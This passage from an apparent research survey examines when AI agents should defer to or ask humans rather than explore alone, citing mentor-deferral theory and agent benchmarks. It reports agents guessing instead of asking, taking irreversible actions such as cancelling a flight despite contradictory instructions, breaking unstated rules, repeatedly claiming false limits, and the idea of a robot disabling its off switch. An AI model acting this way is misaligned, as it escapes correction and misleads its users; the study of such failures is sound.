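That assumption isn't enough on its own. Suppose a scale of situations is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a tiny risk, averaging 1 in 40,000, and the safe action in one section gives no clue about the next. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can cover at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time, which leaves it roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The mentor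 would have been safe throughout. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose questions shrink toward zero as a share of rounds can face a case like this, where catastrophe becomes almost certain.

The problem becomes solvable if we assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a reasonably simple rule. The agent must know a family of candidate rules that includes the mentor's, and the family can't be so flexible that it fits every possible pattern of answers. In a small random share of rounds, the agent asks the mentor what to do and gives less weight to candidate rules that predicted the wrong action, so its mistakes become rare as it learns the rule. In every other round, it uses the weighted rules to pick an action. To keep any mistake small, it asks the mentor instead of acting on that choice unless the mentor has chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation.

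An agent can ask less often over time because each answer also applies to similar situations. If a situation is described only by a temperature between 160 and 180 degrees, and each answer holds for half a degree either way, a few dozen answers for each possible action cover the whole range, however long the agent runs. In a longer run, small risks have more chances to add up, so each answer has to be applied to a narrower range and the agent has to ask more questions. But the number of questions still grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

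*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards and whose actions change what happens next. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, and proves that the average gap per round goes to zero. If n numbers describe each situation, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows what this means, ignoring the constants, which the theorem doesn't specify.

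| Numbers describing a situation | Share of questions in 1 million rounds | Share in 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 18% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

A real plant has far more than ten relevant measurements, so this agent would ask almost constantly for a very long time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

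The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor. An agent that copies a careless mentor is about as careless, and one that already does as well as its mentor isn't guaranteed to improve further. These agents ask when a situation is unfamiliar, so a plateau doesn't prompt them to ask. For example, a reactor that has run at 180 degrees for a month is a very familiar situation.

### How does an agent know that a situation is unfamiliar?

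Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure perfectly how far a new situation is from the old ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. An agent with a bad detector won't ask when it most needs to.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that defers to a mentor without using a measure of distance. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it allows that a future event could bring a reward of −L, where L is large. As long as things go on as before, this seems unlikely to the agent, given its experience. When something new happens, the agent can no longer use past experience to rule out such a reward, and the predicted value of carrying on drops. If that value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

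With L = 99, a 2% chance of being stuck at −99 is enough to make the agent hand control to a mentor, even if it otherwise expects the maximum reward. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance is enough. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, increasingly rare times to learn from it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor in nearly all rounds. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own optimising never causes an event of a given simple kind before a mentor has caused one.

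No computer can run this agent exactly, because it weighs every computable model of the world. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives conditions under which an approximation would still yield to the mentor at the same times as the exact agent. If the approximation's probabilities are off by up to b, its predicted value can be off by (L + 1) × b. With L = 99 and b = 0.01, that error can be 1, the entire range of real rewards. A larger L makes the agent more cautious, but also makes its decision to ask more sensitive to small errors.

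Ebtekar and Cohen's agent treats good surprises like bad ones. It won't achieve anything new that no mentor can achieve. For an agent stuck at 82%, the caution that makes it safe could also keep it from improving.

### Asking or probing?

In the off-switch game, the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent's deference depends on where else it could get the same information and on how well its confidence matches the facts. A stuck agent often has another source, because it can run an experiment.

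In the earlier reactor example, running at 190 degrees has a 30% chance of yielding 90% and otherwise yields 75%, compared with 82% at the present setting. The plant will run for another 100 days. The agent could try 190 degrees for one day and keep whichever setting is better, or it could ask the engineer and stay at the present setting until the answer comes. The table shows the expected gain from each option, in percentage points of yield added up over the 100 days. It leaves out the rule against 190 degrees to compare the options on yield alone.

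| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| One-day trial at 190 | 235.1 |
| Ask an engineer who is always right, answer in one day | 237.6 |
| The same engineer, answer in two days | 235.2 |
| The same engineer, answer in ten days | 216.0 |
| Ask an engineer who is right 90% of the time, answer in two days | 211.2 |

A trial that does no lasting damage is a strong alternative to asking a human, because it takes a day and its result is reliable. Even a perfect answer from the human is better only if it arrives within two days.

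If there is also a 1% chance that 190 degrees would destroy the reactor, and the engineer would know whether it would, the trial's expected gain drops to about 151 and a perfect answer is worth waiting for even if it takes 36 days. The risk of irreversible damage therefore favours asking, provided the agent recognises the danger and the loss matters to its goal.

Even a reliable answer may not change what the agent does. Suppose there is no danger to the reactor, and the engineer who is right 90% of the time says that 190 won't help. The agent now gives 190 a 4.5% chance of being better. A trial would still be worth about 29 points, because it would lose at most 7 points and could gain 8 a day for 98 days. An agent that cares only about yield would therefore run the trial anyway. It treats the answer as a forecast, so asking a question about facts is no substitute for asking permission.

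Consistent errors do less harm than random ones. If the engineer's estimates are always 5 points too high, an agent that has noticed this can subtract 5. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies an agent that has to learn such corrections while deciding which experts' answers are worth buying. The paper limits the combined loss from poor purchases and from corrections the agent hasn't yet learned.

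Asking can help only if the person knows something that the agent doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where the human and the agent each observe only part of the situation. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the deletion program is compatible with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program has a utility of 0.

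| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The agent can raise that average to 1.75 by asking only about the new program, which could crash the computer, and running the old one without asking, since that loses at most 1. In this example, the agent does best by sometimes not asking, even though it shares the user's goals perfectly and the user is perfectly rational.

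If the agent could tell the user which program it has, the user could choose correctly every time and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can pass on everything it has seen, the other can make all the decisions with no loss. A stuck agent that reports what it has found when it asks a question therefore gets a more useful answer and has less reason to act alone. Partial improvements are less reliable, because giving the human more information, or the agent less, can sometimes make the best policy defer less often.

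They also prove that an agent never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own or, in Blackwell's terms, are a garbling of them. If an engineer knows 190 degrees only from logs that the agent has already read, the agent doesn't need to defer to the engineer about the yield. As agents read more of what people have written down, this will be true of more experts. But the engineer may still know things the logs leave out, such as how the plant sounded before its last failure, or how much wear on the pump the owners would accept.

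Sometimes nobody knows the fact the agent needs. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act, and lets it learn only where it can be sure that a mistake won't be catastrophic. The paper proves that no safe way to explore exists if every situation is far from anything familiar. If nobody has ever run the plant at 190 degrees, the engineer can't tell the agent what the yield would be, but can still say whether the operators would allow a trial and what precautions it would need.

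## Do trained agents learn to explore and to ask?

We can use decision theory to work out when an agent would gain from information, but what a trained agent does depends on its training. In small experiments, agents rewarded only for results have learned to explore when exploring improved those results. Language-model agents are worse at asking people, and often guess when they could have found the answer by asking, without any penalty.

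### Exploring without a reward for it

The multi-armed bandit is a common test of exploration. The agent chooses among several slot machines, or "arms", with different payout rates, and learns about an arm only by pulling it.

Suppose the agent knows that one arm gives a reward of 1 on 60% of pulls. Another arm gives a reward of 1 either every time or never, with equal probability. Pulling the unknown arm yields 0.5 on average, which is 0.1 less than the known arm. But half the time the agent finds an arm that yields 0.4 more on every later pull, an average gain of 0.2 per pull. The agent should stay with the known arm if it has only one pull left, but with 30 left, trying the unknown arm raises its expected total reward by 5.7, provided it can remember the result.

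Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether training can produce this behaviour without a bonus for exploring. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, to estimate the reward from each action in a three-armed bandit, and the agent took the action with the highest estimate. After every episode, or round of play, the payout rates had a 1 in n chance of changing, so each set of rates lasted n episodes on average.

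The table compares the agent with two standard strategies. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from that arm's current probability distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The ε-greedy strategy usually pulls the arm with the highest average payout so far and sometimes picks one at random. A score of 0 is the average for random choice, and 1 is the score of a player that knows the best arm.

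| Average episodes before the rates change | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

The agent also needed enough memory. With room for only 32 tokens (the units of text a language model reads), its score at n = 30 fell to −0.052. But more memory didn't always help. The agent scored 0.792 with 256 tokens and 0.704 with 1,024.

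The bottom row of the table doesn't quite show that exploration disappears when nothing repeats, which is what Rentschler and Roberts conclude. If the payout rates change after every episode, past results can't guide the next choice, and no strategy can beat random choice on average. An agent would therefore score about zero whether or not it had stopped exploring.

They also used Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes, and earns more for taking fewer steps. The agent scored 0.670 when each map lasted 30 episodes on average, 0.441 at 10, 0.254 at 3 and −0.050 at 1. This game needed more memory than the bandit, and cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 lowered the top score to 0.120. On one map they examined closely, the agent explored outward from its starting point over successive episodes, then spent more of its time on routes to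 the goal. In other runs, some agents wasted time walking into walls, and some found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

### When later rewards don't count

In those runs, training gave the agent credit for rewards in later episodes, which makes an early loss worthwhile. Rentschler and Roberts then removed that credit, so only the current episode counted. In the two-arm example, an agent trained this way should always take the arm that gives a reward 60% of the time. But in the bandit experiment, the agent performed about as well as before. In Frozen Lake, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still well above random play.

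Rentschler and Roberts hypothesize that the model was accidentally doing something close to Thompson sampling. Its estimate for an arm shifts with the details of the history in its memory, so an arm it knows little about will sometimes get the highest estimate. The estimates settle down as results accumulate. As this would predict, the agent's choices varied a lot at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. If the hypothesis is right, these agents explored because their estimates were noisy, and training had given them no incentive to learn anything.

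The experiments are small, with one model and two simple games. The training data came from random play, so the agents never had to explore to get it. Rentschler and Roberts also filled each agent's memory with more random play before testing it. They inferred exploration mainly from total reward, which only indirectly measures how much information an agent sought.

### Language agents with several attempts

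In a more realistic experiment, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*) trained a language-model agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tasks it could attempt up to three times. After each failure, the agent wrote a short reflection that it could read on its next attempt. A win on the second attempt counted 0.6 times as much as a win on the first, and a win on the third counted 0.36 times as much.

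The table shows success rates for this method, LaMer, and for the best of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods tested. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every attempt separately.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper (finding hidden mines) | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
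| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the agent trained with LaMer did worse than one trained with the ordinary method on the first attempt, but much better by the third. The later gains outweigh the early loss under LaMer's training score, which weights the three attempts 1, 0.6 and 0.36. On MineSweeper, the weighted average is 0.60 for LaMer and 0.54 for the ordinary method.

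Some of the gain probably has little to do with uncovering hidden facts. In Sokoban, the agent can see the whole board from the start, so the improvement there must come mostly from working out what went wrong in earlier attempts. Success on MineSweeper also rose to 80.5% when the agent kept only its reflections in memory, and not the full record of earlier attempts.

The behaviour carried over to similar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. Agents trained with LaMer completed 81.0% of the tasks that required cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for agents trained the ordinary way, and 50.2% of those that required moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. Li, Chang and Garcia had found almost no transfer between their three question games, but those games were much less alike than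 the household chores.

### Agents rewarded for novelty

Some designers reward exploration with a curiosity bonus for observations that the agent does not predict. This fails when something never becomes predictable. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave agents an action that switched it to a random picture. The agents could never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never ran out, and they took far longer to learn to reach the maze's goal. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. A bonus for information gain avoids it, because Lindley's formula subtracts irreducible noise.

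The computer scientist Laurent Orseau has defined agents whose final goal is knowledge. His 2011 versions valued observations they had considered improbable, so random noise would also attract them. In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed a version that ignores noise because it values information about which environment it is in. These agents are mathematical definitions that no computer can run exactly. Unlike an agent that explores only to earn more reward, a knowledge-seeking agent never has to weigh exploring against earning a reward. It values only learning, so it would study even the gauge on the disused tank.

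The exploration that Rentschler and Roberts's agents learned looks more like a strategy for a particular kind of game than a drive. A drive would persist even when exploring no longer helped, but these agents explored less as they gained experience, and some stopped as soon as they found a goal. The agents trained without credit for later rewards come closer to having a drive, since they explored with no incentive to do so, but their exploring faded too.

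A direct test of whether exploration is a drive or a learned strategy would give an agent trained on long-lasting arms a single pull when it already knows one good arm. An agent that had learned a strategy would pull the known arm, while an agent with a drive would often try another. Rentschler and Roberts did not run a test like this, so calling the behaviour a drive would go beyond their evidence.

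### Guessing instead of asking

Asking a person is often the easiest way to get missing information, and according to the theory of asking, an agent should do so when the person is reliable and the answer takes little time or effort to get. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do this. The researchers removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplied the missing fact if the question was about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

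The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts. Recall is the share of missing facts that the model asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant.

| Model and tasks | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
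| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop in solved tasks exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an agent had to find every missing fact to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of finding each of four facts would find all four only 41% of the time. But recall itself was low. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

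Asking a question didn't lower an agent's chance of passing, so by Good's theorem a rational agent had nothing to lose by asking. Trinh and colleagues blame agents' failure to ask on the usual benchmarks, which give a lucky guess the same score as an answer reached by asking a careful question. They also found that in 45% of the Claude failures they classed under "alignment", the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer without asking.

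In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a wider set of situations where they should hold back, either by refusing or by asking. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, and the other task has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a contradiction between two records. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

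These agents were no more careful when they couldn't undo a mistake, though in theory they should have been. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the cases where acting would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of the cases that required only a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Greater skill didn't help much either, since a model that could complete the first version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second.

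### What agents ask about

How often an agent asks depends partly on its harness, the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its actions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, in 20,160 runs. Each of its 48 tasks had a complete version and six versions that left something vague or missing. Agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked for clarification in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. The rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. If a model had a strong drive to ask, changing its harness should have less effect than this.

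Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have done with answers. They replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's results on the complete task. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and broke none of the task's rules.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
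|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Inputs or other context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the rules were missing, agents finished as many tasks as ever but almost always broke a rule. Judging by the small estimated gain from answers, they asked a question in only about 4% of those runs. This is partly excusable, since an agent may have no sign that an unstated rule exists. But agents also did poorly when the rules were merely vague, following them in 46.6% of runs. A missing rule gives an agent less reason to ask than a missing goal does, because the agent can keep working without the rule. An agent whose score has stopped improving may therefore ask how to raise it without asking which methods are allowed.

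### When a question still helps

An agent can also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents incomplete instructions and supplying the missing fact at a fixed point in the task, whether or not the agent had asked. The study covers 84 task variants, four models and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real software.

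| Missing fact and benchmark | Never supplied | After 10% of the task | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Rule, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

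On the short tasks, agents that learned the goal halfway through did hardly better than agents that never learned it. Gulati and colleagues' figures mostly don't support their conclusion that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none. On software repairs, even very late answers helped. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, so differences of a few points mean little.

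Agents often can't ask everything at the start because they don't yet know what they are missing. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task and ask questions without looking at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent has to do some work to discover what it needs to ask, but the longer it works before asking, the more it may have to redo. A plateau is a late point to start asking, because an agent that has misunderstood its goal may have done a lot of work based on the mistake by the time its progress stops.

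Gulati and colleagues also observed 300 sessions in which agents could ask whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions (3% compared with 11%). Trinh and colleagues describe rare asking as typical of the GPT family, but here a GPT model asked the most. The two studies used different model versions and set-ups, and their conflicting results are another reason to doubt that a model has a fixed tendency to ask.

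### Training and prompting agents to ask

Training can improve an agent's choice of questions. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B, an open model, a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing fact and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, they added a reward equal to the share of missing facts the model had found. After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model's recall, precision and success all rose on 30 new tasks of that type. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, though by less. Precision rose along with recall, so the model had learned to ask better questions and not just more of them, which is closer to a skill than to a drive.

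Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters to ask the user questions on an agent's behalf, and rewarded it for the information it gained. Each question and answer earned a reward equal to the increase in the log probability that the model gave to the user's true goal, and staying silent earned zero. This resembles the reward of Orseau's later agent, but it covers only information about the user's goal. If the simulated user revealed the goal in reply to any vague question, the model could earn the reward without learning to ask good ones, so Deng and colleagues used a simulated user that answered only specific, relevant questions.

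They trained the model on retail customer-service tasks and tested it with five different agents on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the model asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model several times larger asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. Rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good also worked badly. With one agent, it cut success on the airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%.

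These gains are modest, and there were only 50 airline tasks. They also couldn't have been much larger for the weakest agents. Telling one of them everything the user wanted at the start raised its success rate only from 15.4% to 18%, so most of its failures had some other cause.

Developers who can't retrain a model can change its prompt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate, at every step, their confidence in their next action and how incomplete the user's request seemed. If the incompleteness rating reached 0.5, the agent had to ask the user a question. With a single confidence score, an agent can't distinguish a hard task from a vague one, and only a vague one calls for a question.

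Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately vague. The method scored about 0.28 higher on average than asking the model for one confidence number, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the vague household tasks, and 94% of its requests were warranted. On the shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the vague ones, and 27% of its requests were warranted. Average task success across all of Matsnev's benchmarks fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents spending part of their reasoning on whether the request was clear, which left less for the task.

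Another approach is to compare possible answers. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs for the same request and asks a question when the programs behave differently, as a learner that queries by disagreement does. *CONTRA* (2026) finds that this method produces many unnecessary questions, while coding agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary ones. Its method checks candidate questions before asking them and uses each answer to choose the next question or stop. With at most five questions per task, it balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than the three comparison methods on all four models tested.

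### Coding agents in real use

In benchmarks, a simulated user waits silently for a question, while real users often refine their requests and correct the agent as it works. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 programming sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. *SWE-chat* (2026), also using real sessions, finds that the most common type of user keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. A language model rated 87.5% of those sessions at least half successful. A wrong guess does less harm when somebody is there to correct it, so benchmarks may overstate the damage from guessing under supervision, and they are a better guide to agents that work alone.

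There are few counts of how often deployed agents stop to ask. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) gives one for a single project, in which a person worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to speed up programs that run on graphics processors. The agent asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. It said 126 times that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible, and an automatic check sent it back to work 59 times.

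This agent kept reporting a plateau, and its questions were mostly about whether to stop. The changes of course came from the person's questions. At each turning point that *Ask, Don't Equip* traces in detail, a question from the person led the agent to take a new measurement that it could have taken earlier with the tools it already had.

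## When does gathering information become risky?

Good's theorem states that a free observation never lowers an agent's expected utility, provided that observing has no effect beyond what the agent learns. The theorem also counts only the agent's own utility. In practice, gathering information can cause irreparable damage, harm people whose losses the agent doesn't count, or change the answer the agent gets.

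### Trying everything

The reactor agent can't tell from its records whether 190 degrees would be much better than 180, whether three days at 190 would work where one day had failed, or whether it should switch between 165 and 190 every hour. There are always more untested possibilities, so an agent determined not to miss any improvement has to keep experimenting.

An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen to such an agent or move permanently out of its reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which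 means that it no longer gets any real opportunity to destroy itself.

Suppose the agent has held the reactor at 190 degrees for three days on five occasions and will never do so again, although it keeps getting the chance. There is a possible environment that would have looked exactly the same so far, but where a sixth attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent would always fall short of the best possible reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of attempts. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat every course of action without limit, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving falls towards zero as it keeps repeating it.

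The theorem requires the agent to do well in every computable environment, including those with traps it can never leave. Much reinforcement learning research avoids traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. The theorem also assumes that the real environment never offers near-perfect rewards forever, since an agent that found them could stop exploring.

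The agent is certain to be destroyed only if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action would destroy it with at least some fixed probability. If engineers removed every hazard, the agent would count as incapacitated but come to no harm. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

An agent that falls into a trap and gets low rewards forever still counts as asymptotically optimal, because it is doing as well as it can from there. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues consider asymptotic optimality an unsuitable standard for high-stakes work.

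The theorem may seem irrelevant to practice, because no real agent runs forever or has to succeed in every conceivable world. An agent that just maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can decide that a possibility is too unlikely to be worth another try. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a 50% chance to B always giving 0 and a 25% chance to B already giving 1. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before.

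On a scale where 1 means the maximum reward at every step, always choosing A is worth 0.5. Trying B once at the start, and keeping to whichever action then looks better, is worth:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The agent should therefore try B. Suppose it tries B again at step 100 and still gets no reward. The chance that B will never give a reward is now 99%, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up on B for good. If B would have started giving rewards at step 150, the agent will miss them, but it judges that chance too small to pursue. An asymptotically optimal agent can't dismiss any possibility this way. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried it.

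The theorem doesn't apply to a less ambitious agent, but such an agent can still be dangerous. If it doesn't know about a danger at 190 degrees, or its goal takes no account of a ruined reactor, it may decide that one trial is worthwhile, and one trial can be enough to ruin the reactor. Its designers can also bring it closer to the theorem's conditions by telling it, when it is stuck, to continue until it is certain that no improvement remains. This is close to requiring asymptotic optimality.

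Cohen and colleagues' own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred on about 7% of steps. But the mentor makes only Mentee's exploration safe. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly expects an action to be harmless.

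### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose an experiment gives the agent a benefit of 10 toward its goal and a loss of 2, but harms bystanders by 15. The agent runs the experiment because its own net gain is 8, though the net result for everyone is a loss of 7.

Economists call the bystanders' 15 a negative externality, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as an uncompensated cost that falls on third parties. The formula for the value of information includes this cost only if the agent's utility does. If the agent gives bystanders' losses a weight of w compared with its own, it values the experiment at:

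10 − 2 − 15w

The agent will hold back if w, the weight it gives bystanders relative to its own goal, is more than about 0.53. It can therefore care less about bystanders than about its own goal and still hold back, but it has to know that they will lose something.

Loss of privacy is easy to overlook because it can affect people the agent never observed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that what a system learns about one person can change another person's position. For example, a technician might let the reactor agent read their shift notes, which reveal that the whole night shift skips a safety check. The technician's colleagues may then be in trouble even though they never agreed to let the agent learn this.

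Collecting data can also overload shared systems. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing the service for everyone else. Bots that collect training data for AI companies have already slowed or crashed university library sites, as Maimann (2026) reports in *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots, putting public access at risk*. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA*, describes similar pressure on web archives and open collections of software and research. These bots show how much disruption data collection can cause, but they are weak evidence about agents that have stopped improving, because collecting data is the task companies gave them.

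People's time is another shared resource. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025) models people who look at alternatives mainly to find out how much they value what they already have. They take up the time of those offering the alternatives, with little chance of a deal, and can crowd out people who want to switch. A reactor agent would do the same if it asked six suppliers for detailed quotes just to check that its current catalyst was good value.

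Information can also benefit people other than the agent. According to the same paper, a searcher who ignores what others could learn may explore too little. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, defends automated collection of public web pages because journalists use it to investigate discrimination and archivists use it to preserve old pages, while granting that AI bots can take sites offline. If the agent's experiment also gave other plants information worth 20, the overall result would be a gain of 13. But the bystanders would still lose 15 while others benefited, and the overall gain wouldn't give the agent the right to decide who should lose.

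Sometimes an experiment doesn't have to leave anyone worse off. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) studies online services that sometimes show a user an option that looks worse, to serve later users better. It constructs a case where a standard learning algorithm serves a minority much worse when it also serves the majority than when it serves the minority alone. In a slightly different case, the minority is served better when the algorithm also serves the majority, and no algorithm can always match the better of the two results.

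But they also prove that if users' circumstances vary enough, an algorithm that never deliberately explores does almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly disappears, because the natural variation provides the information. An agent on a plateau is less likely to benefit. Any better setting that normal variation in the raw material could reveal would probably have shown up before the yield stopped rising.

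The law usually makes whoever is responsible pay for the harm. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, stops a principal from taking the gains of an agent's dealings while refusing liability for the harm. If the reactor's owner always had to pay the bystanders 15, and the agent counted that payment as a cost, the agent would also value the experiment at −7.

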